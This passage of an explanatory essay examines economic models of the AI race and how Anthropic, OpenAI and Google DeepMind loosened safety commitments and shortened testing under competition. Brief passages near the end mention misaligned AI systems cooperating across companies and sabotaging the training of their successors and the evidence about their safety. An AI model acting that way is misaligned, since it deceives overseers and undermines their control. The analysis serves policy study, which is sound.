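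Here h is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. S, the stock of safety knowledge, grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of research adds about 1.03 and cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

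A company that slows down therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but also spends more months exposed to the danger there. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. If safety research taught nobody anything, V would be negative, because delay would only prolong the exposure. With the paper's numbers, V is positive, and larger for a fast company than for a slow one.

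### When a company accepts one more month

The companies also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves their chances of winning it. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A company a year ahead of two level rivals would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level. The odds would stay the same if every company arrived a month earlier.

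The winner receives a prize Π, and every company, including the winner, keeps a business worth B. With N companies, the prize is a share π = Π/(Π + NB) of the total value at stake. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all of that value for everyone.

Suppose N level companies are racing and one of them considers finishing a month later. Its own development becomes safer by V. Because each company contributes one Nth of the industry's danger, the hazard that hangs over all of them falls by V/N. Against this, the company has to wait a month longer for its money, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. That chance starts at 1/N and falls by κ(N − 1)/N², which lowers the company's expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. The company accepts the delay if

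V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or, multiplying by N, V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together. The industry's hazard then falls by the full V and no company's chance of winning changes, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r. Companies slow down until V has dropped to the minimum that makes delay worthwhile, which is Nr + κ(N − 1)π when they race and r under a common rule.

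With three companies, r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle for a racing company has these parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for the money | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total for a racing company | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |
| Total under a common rule | r | 0.25 |

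The externality arises because a company that slows down alone bears the full loss from waiting but removes only its own third of the danger, and its rivals benefit from that reduction without slowing down themselves. Altogether, a racing company requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month of delay as the same companies would under a common rule.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

| Who sets the speed | Research share | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
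| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is tiny but not quite a halt. After 69 months of doubling every six months, installed computing power is nearly 2,900 times what it was, and 0.06 percent of that is more than three times what a racing company used for research at the start. The result depends on almost six years of this growth and on companies caring only about what they have at the end, since the calculation leaves out revenue from customers along the way. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 0.06 percent.

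The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest, so that the prize goes to a company at random, lowers it from 75 to 12 percent. The contest therefore accounts for 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent of the difference.

One can also remove the externality first. Suppose each company counts the whole hazard of its own research, instead of a third of it, but still competes for the prize. The hurdle drops to r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.75 percent a month. The companies put 3.1 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. Then removing the contest lowers that chance to 6 percent, a drop equal to only 39 percent of the gap. Gan reports the contest's share under each order and the average of the two, 65 percent.

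The share of the race due to the contest depends on which of the two forces is counted first, because they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large, and the prize is the largest of those gains. Asking for the contest's share is therefore like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Removing either force would slow the companies a great deal, even if the other remained.

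### Where the numbers come from

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of the real danger. Gan took the 75 percent, the 18 months and the three companies from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. It gives the figures "for the sake of example" and says that both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend are highly uncertain.

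Gan takes the benefit of delay from the same example. The AI Futures Project supposed that having outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government cap it, might lower the risk from 75 percent to around 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a twelve-month pause and works backwards to how much must be learned from each month of safety research. This is a substantial reinterpretation, and V depends heavily on it. If the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the model could no longer reproduce the assumed race.

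The racing speed is also an input. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then picks the κ that would make them want to. The model therefore isn't evidence that companies race, or that they race this fast. It does support the claim that if companies choose that speed despite a 75 percent danger, impatience and the externality can't be the whole reason. Together, those two justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent a month, while a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent.

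The contest accounts for less of the gap when the danger is smaller. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. The contest then accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44. If the chance at full speed is below roughly 12 percent, the companies would exceed the assumed speed even with no prize to compete for. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, but those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and such a takeoff should make the danger greater.

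The calculation also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. No value of κ then makes 50 percent the companies' best choice, because each month of delay means another month of exposure to a much more concentrated danger. A takeoff this short is still not safe, because the companies put everything they can into research when κ stays at 0.075 and the takeoff lasts 9 or 12 months.

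### Restraint, publication and extra safety work

In the model, a company that slows down leads the others to slow too, but this lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule binding all three would. If one company cuts its research to the 0.06 percent of the common rule, the other two go down from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If one company makes a milder cut to 5 percent, its rivals go down only to 44 percent and the chance of catastrophe to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if everyone made the same cut. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't hold, according to Gan, since each would gain by speeding up while the others kept their word.

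Rivals don't always slow down when one company does. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize, and so more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution. But a month's head start also adds more to a rival's chance of winning when one competitor has slowed, which favours speed. Gan finds that when one of N evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the others do too if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2). With two companies that is always true. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times, so one company's restraint is less likely to spread as the number of companies grows.

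The most surprising result is that if every company publishes each capability finding at once, companies face the hurdle of the common rule, V = r, without anyone imposing it. Nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also moves the shared technology and the shared danger for everyone, so the externality disappears too. Real publication falls well short of this. Gan points out that a delay before release restores some of the head start, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what is published. The model also treats the danger as misalignment, so it leaves out misuse of the findings, which could matter as much as speed in a real decision about openness.

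More safety effort helps, but the companies cancel part of the gain by going faster. If all three had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they would put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced 25 percent more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but the companies would raise their research share to 61 percent, bringing the chance to 66 percent. Across the range of improvements in the paper, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to reduce the danger somewhat without slowing the race, because it calls for safety audits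 but sets no limit on speed.

### Do more competitors mean more danger?

In Gan's baseline, the hurdle for accepting a month of delay is 5.0 percent with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. As the number of companies grows, research shares rise from 11 to 50 to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 percent.

This comparison assumes that each newcomer brings its own chips but doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each newcomer adds its own danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three companies, and beyond that each company may slow down as rivals arrive. But there are also more companies that could go wrong, and in the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five, the total danger still rose with each company added.

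*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. It models companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. The companies share a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its part between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so the industry moves faster and is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it builds AGI. Because the total is fixed, the extra danger comes entirely from how the companies split it.

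They also find that a company can expect to gain from somebody achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explained in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Such a company could warn about the race and ask for regulation while still racing, without contradicting itself.

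The same threshold matters for policies that limit access to chips. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether they raise or lower the danger depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can make the outcome safer because companies put some of those resources into safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few companies and reduce it when there are many.

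The rule that more rivals bring more danger has exceptions, including the one Armstrong and colleagues found when each team knows only its own capability. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that rivalry can even make companies too slow. In their model, two companies decide when to release a system that may be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can push both to release too early. But when their technologies are similar and testing before release reveals little, each may prefer to let the other go first and see what happens. This caution depends on being able to learn from a rival's failure. The model lets companies withdraw an unsafe system in the next period, which would not help if the failure were a permanent loss of control.

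On balance, the models give good reason to expect companies to rush more when they have more rivals, at least when being first is worth a lot. That alone doesn't make mergers a good policy. Gan's comparison leaves out what customers gain from competition, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances.

### When companies can watch each other and respond

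In Gan's model, each company chooses one speed and keeps it, so none can respond when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment while watching each other's progress. Safety advances at its own fixed pace, a fraction g of the companies' top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays level with safety. Once it gets ahead, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

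At top speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Safety moves at a fraction g of that speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 40 percent a year, β is 20 percent and g is one half. If both companies race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year. If both slow to the speed of safety, their profits grow by 10 percent. Slowing down together lowers each company's growth by 10 percentage points a year, or (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone loses half the growth from its own progress, which is 20 percentage points, or (1 − g)α.

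If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, these two costs divide the possibilities as follows:

| Yearly risk while ahead of safety | What the companies do |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10% | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between 10% and 20% | Either racing or pacing can sustain itself |
| Above 20% | Pacing can sustain itself, and constant racing can't |

So a race continues only as long as the risk is low compared with the profits from going faster. The companies in this example would race on even at a risk of 9 percent a year, which makes a disaster within eight years more likely than not. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they also counted society's losses.

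In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in the stag hunt between two companies in the previous section. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company with a small lead that slows to the pace of safety and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In their numerical example, the leader then earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. This small difference is enough to keep the companies racing even though both would like to stop.

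Restraint also depends on how quickly the companies notice a breach. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival can gain a lead in secret. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay in noticing breaches to their model, pacing in the middle range lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it. Knowing about rivals made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose only once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it lets a company respond when a rival speeds up.

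Better monitoring does not always help, even when companies can respond. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a company that stops can never restart. They find that two companies will not go beyond a certain level of capability if each sees immediately when the other stops, and they say the argument extends to more than two. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. But if the companies also doubt each other's rationality, learning somewhat faster can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

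### Where the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over voluntary restraint. Gan concludes that a pledge to go slowly would collapse, while Fudenberg and Koh find that companies could keep to a safe pace without any government if the risk were high enough. Both results depend on whether companies can respond to cheating. A company gains by cheating if nobody can react, but often doesn't if rivals notice quickly and can start racing in response. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results.

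Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company acting first. If it can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone may be better off. Gan agrees that competitors slow down when the first company's restraint is large, but finds the effect too small to replace a common rule. The result also depends heavily on competitors believing the commitment, which is difficult because a company that has fallen behind has good reason to reconsider.

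The models also differ on whether extreme danger would stop a race by itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, and Choi and colleagues find that above some level of risk neither company releases its system early. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, companies can keep racing even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect", in which a catastrophe that would strike both rivals, whoever caused it, drops out of each one's decision. Whether danger stops the race depends mainly on whether a company believes that its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. Holding back only forfeits the prize if a rival would cause the disaster anyway, but it may end the race if the rival is watching and is just as afraid.

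That belief is hard for real companies to form. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, the two companies agree on exactly how far safety has advanced and how fast the risk grows beyond that point. Without such agreement, a rival could not tell a company that thought its next model was safe from one that had decided to race, and would respond to both in the same way.

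## What competition has changed inside AI companies

If the models are right, a company will be reluctant to promise caution unless its rivals do too. Safety frameworks offer a way to check this, because companies publish them with dates and often leave old versions online. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first such framework in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In the first version, Anthropic refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse, but by version 3 it gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for promising less.

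### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each higher level required stricter protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and stricter conditions for releasing it. If a model's capabilities outpaced the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release until the safeguards were ready.

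The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which business partners would keep the models they already had. It also promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power) had grown fourfold.

Anthropic's policy made almost no allowance for careless rivals. The company would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI, because it feared that any other baseline could lead to a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British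 government, described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace the change to a footnote in version 2.0. The exception had previously required a rogue state, but the footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. But the first page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

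On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. In the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem", because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and it kept that sentence in the July version. It was therefore responding to a forecast of how its rivals would behave.

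| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Pause training or delay release | No general commitment to pause |
| If a rival lacks safeguards | No change, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic doesn't commit to the strictest safeguards |
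| Regular assessment | Every three months | Every six months | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

The new policy lists safeguards in two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. They differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own column is mostly a list of work. The company plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep detailed logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for trouble, assess its models' behaviour, and publish the findings. Its recommendation to the industry is a list of results, and is much harder to meet. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal the model for catastrophic use, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it that way, and that the model itself is unlikely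 to cause a catastrophe.

Williams and Freund note that this reverses Anthropic's starting point, which used to be strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals lagged. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. It gave up a promise about more capable models but didn't remove any protection already in place, including the level 3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025.

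### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
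| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. The collective action problem is worst in that case, which is probably also the most likely one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The policy does not define how long a lead has to be to count as significant.

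The "highly capable" standard is also hard to meet. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress and that pace looks likely to increase further. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady. The commitments to delay could therefore take effect only after AI systems were already doing much of the research.

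The second commitment resembles the strategy of starting safe and then copying one's rival, which does well in some of the race models. But it applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company would stop it from applying, even if that company's safeguards were excellent. Anthropic tries to reduce this problem by publishing its own risk assessments and encouraging others to do the same.

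The policy also lets Anthropic base decisions partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' systems already pose so much. Anthropic had ruled this argument out in 2023. If it now relies on the argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

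### The company's defence and its critics

Anthropic's announcement of the new policy gives a somewhat different explanation from the policy itself. Anthropic (2026) says three difficulties together made the old policy unworkable. The company's tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but couldn't show that they were high either. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The company cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

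Another argument, which Williams and Freund find persuasive, is that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Williams and Freund say Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it formally and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last, though their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative.

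Williams and Freund still have several objections. Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because it no longer has to break its word to do so. Other companies could follow by weakening their own commitments without adding any transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, and it must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also suggest promises Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before it deploys very capable models. Neither would have slowed Anthropic down much, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why they are missing.

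Critics also accuse Anthropic of having made the old promise sound firmer than it was. The company's statements are mixed. When it announced its first policy, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety falls behind, but the policy itself explicitly committed the company to pausing. Anthropic had also reserved the right to change the policy. Williams and Freund say they were less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. That makes the loss smaller, but it also means the field's best-known commitment may have offered little protection for more than two years.

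### The same idea at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's two closest US rivals have similar provisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

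The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the safety of frontier AI as a global public good and argues that some safeguards lose much of their value if only one developer adopts them. It presents these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

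Relaxing safeguards because of a rival's release makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second company's refusal to help protects the public less, since a would-be attacker can use the first model. This reasoning applies less well to loss of control, because a misaligned system at one company doesn't make a misaligned system at another any less dangerous, and may make it more dangerous if the two can work together. A policy for relaxing safeguards therefore needs to distinguish between these cases, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk at least gives the company a reason to do so.

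OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released a system, while Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a rival was on track to build one. OpenAI's version is easier for outsiders to check. But each company judges its rivals' safeguards, usually without seeing them in full, and has an interest in finding them inadequate. Conditional promises also put the companies in something like the stag hunt. If one weakens its safeguards, the others may do so too, and each can blame another.

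### Less time for testing

The time companies spend on testing gives some evidence of what they do, beyond what they promise in their policies. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reported that the company squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to launch it in May 2024. Staff were invited to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

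In spring 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days for work that had once taken months, and blamed pressure to keep up with competitors (Criddle, 2025, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation and other improvements had made its tests more efficient.

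This is credible evidence that testing periods became much shorter at one company, but weaker evidence that the tests became worse. A computer can run thousands of questions overnight, but it may not replace an expert who spends weeks working out what a new model can do. A later model may also need fewer tests if it differs little from one the company has already examined. Judging whether testing got worse would require knowing how many serious problems each round found and how many appeared only after release.

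Anthropic's experience shows that a tight schedule can make testing worse even when a company sets it for safety. The company's public log of policy changes records that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The extra days improved the results. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between full assessments to six months to avoid rushed work. This may have led to better assessments, even though it looks like a weaker requirement.

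More frequent releases can also make long studies out of date by the time they finish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or about one every three months. At that rate, a six-month laboratory study would describe a model two releases old. To assess biological risks, Anthropic supported a long trial in a wet laboratory, where people do physical experiments, to find out how much its models helped. The company says such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Smaller, more frequent steps can make each model easier to assess because it resembles the last one, but they don't help with questions that take half a year to answer.

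### How to tell competition from learning or cost

A company can change its safety policy because of pressure from rivals, because it has learned something, or because the old policy was expensive. One way to tell these reasons apart is to ask which changes Anthropic would have made without rivals.

Without competitors, Anthropic would probably still have lengthened the testing interval, since rushed tests are no more useful to a monopolist. It would probably also have replaced fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for strong safety arguments, because it had found that models could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it, and competition didn't cause that problem.

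Another change looks more like a response to cost. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. It activated the level 3 protections the same month. The company explained that the dangers in question would come mainly from large numbers of users, not from a few employees able to steal a model. That may be correct, but the timing suggests that the difficulty of protecting against insiders mattered too. Neither the explanation nor the timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to a particular rival.

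The October 2024 exception differs because a company with no rivals would have no use for it. It shows that concern about competitors shaped the text, but not that Anthropic ever released a less safe model because of them.

The promise to pause is the hardest case because cost can't be neatly separated from competition when a company with rivals loses much more by waiting. Some of the security the promise might have required was impossible for any company at the time. A company without rivals could have waited until it became possible and lost only the income from the delay, but Anthropic also expected to lose its place at the frontier.

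The company's own account can't settle whether competition drove its decision, because a company that mainly wanted revenue would also have reason to blame its rivals, which sounds better. Better evidence would include internal messages that mention a rival's launch date when managers cut a test, a pattern of companies loosening their safeguards only when they have close competitors, or a company tightening its safeguards again after its rivals did. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk could supply some of this evidence, because they require the company to record how competitors influenced a decision. Outsiders will learn little from these rules if Anthropic never invokes them.

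On the evidence so far, competition clearly changed what companies wrote, and people inside OpenAI say it cut the time for testing. It is much less certain how much more dangerous the resulting models were.

### When competition rewards safety

Rivalry can also make companies more cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but says that Anthropic has tried since its founding to get companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that when one company shows a responsible practice is possible, market pressure pushes others to adopt it. He distinguishes this from trying to build safe AI before anyone else builds unsafe AI.

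Amodei's main example is hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a practice it was known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy a safety technique once Anthropic publishes it, which takes fewer resources than inventing their own.

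These mechanisms are plausible, particularly hiring, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But almost all the evidence comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits from the story, and he gives no example of a rival that changed a specific practice in response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may mention the practices it admires even if those practices didn't decide their choice. Other companies could then get a false idea of what matters to recruits.

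The spread of safety frameworks is better documented. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Some also use filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since required some developers to have safety frameworks.

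Other developers faced pressures besides Anthropic's example, though. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, within days of a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such policies. Crediting competition with stronger promises therefore calls for the same caution as blaming it for weaker ones. Imitation can also weaken promises. Other developers copied Anthropic when it promised to pause, and its example may now lead them to drop similar promises.

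A race to the top should work best for safeguards that are easy to see and place little burden on developers. A filter that blocks dangerous answers slows development very little, and recruits and customers can see a published report. A long delay is a heavy burden, and few people outside the company can tell whether it was needed. Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better safeguard applies only if the cost would be similar or lower. The practices that matter most for keeping control of advanced AI may be burdensome, such as slower development or years of work on understanding models.

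Amodei also admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but makes the whole field move faster. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks the trade-off is a poor one if Anthropic's idea of good safety is still inadequate, as he believes it is. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the race to the top still works when a company isn't in front, though less strongly.

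### Liability, reputation and the example of self-driving cars

Customers and courts can also make carelessness expensive. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave existing liability intact, so that a company remains responsible for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, even if it has complied with every regulation. He doesn't think liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest as a deterrent to the largest possible disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

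In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the most developed argument that markets and ordinary regulation can handle a race. The two computer scientists expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and people to keep control over it. They point out that companies have often raced to the bottom, in industries including mining, steamboats and meatpacking, and that these races ended when regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety.

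Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of safety helping a business succeed. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded cautiously, published safety data and became the market leader. Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In October 2023, another vehicle in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after the fatal crash described earlier. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and investigations, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains to be seen how much this will hurt the company.

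Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the link between safety and success in these cases is causal. This is convincing for Cruise, because losing its permits stopped its cars from operating. But the comparison covers only four companies, which also differed in funding, technology and business plans. Waymo could be patient partly because it had a rich parent company. As Narayanan and Kapoor stress, regulation played a part as well as markets. California could take away a company's permit, and that threat gave companies a business reason to be cautious.

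Frontier AI has so far had few cases like Waymo's, in which competition encouraged caution. When a car injures someone, the harm is visible and the police usually know whose car it was, whereas harm from an AI model is often hard to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that competition among social media companies, which use AI to choose what people see, did not produce similar caution.

Their approach also relies on controlling AI where people use it, through the regulators of each industry, but some of the danger may come earlier. According to Anthropic's policy, the near-term risk of sabotage by misaligned AI is most relevant to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where they could affect the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. Customers can't stop this internal use by refusing to buy the system, and a transport department can't stop it by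 taking vehicles off the road. The self-driving example is good evidence that competition can reward safety when failures are visible and a regulator can act on them. It is therefore more useful for AI in hospitals or vehicles than for AI that companies use to build more AI.

### Delays and restraint in 2026

If competition left companies no choice at all, none of them would ever hold back alone. Several did in 2026.

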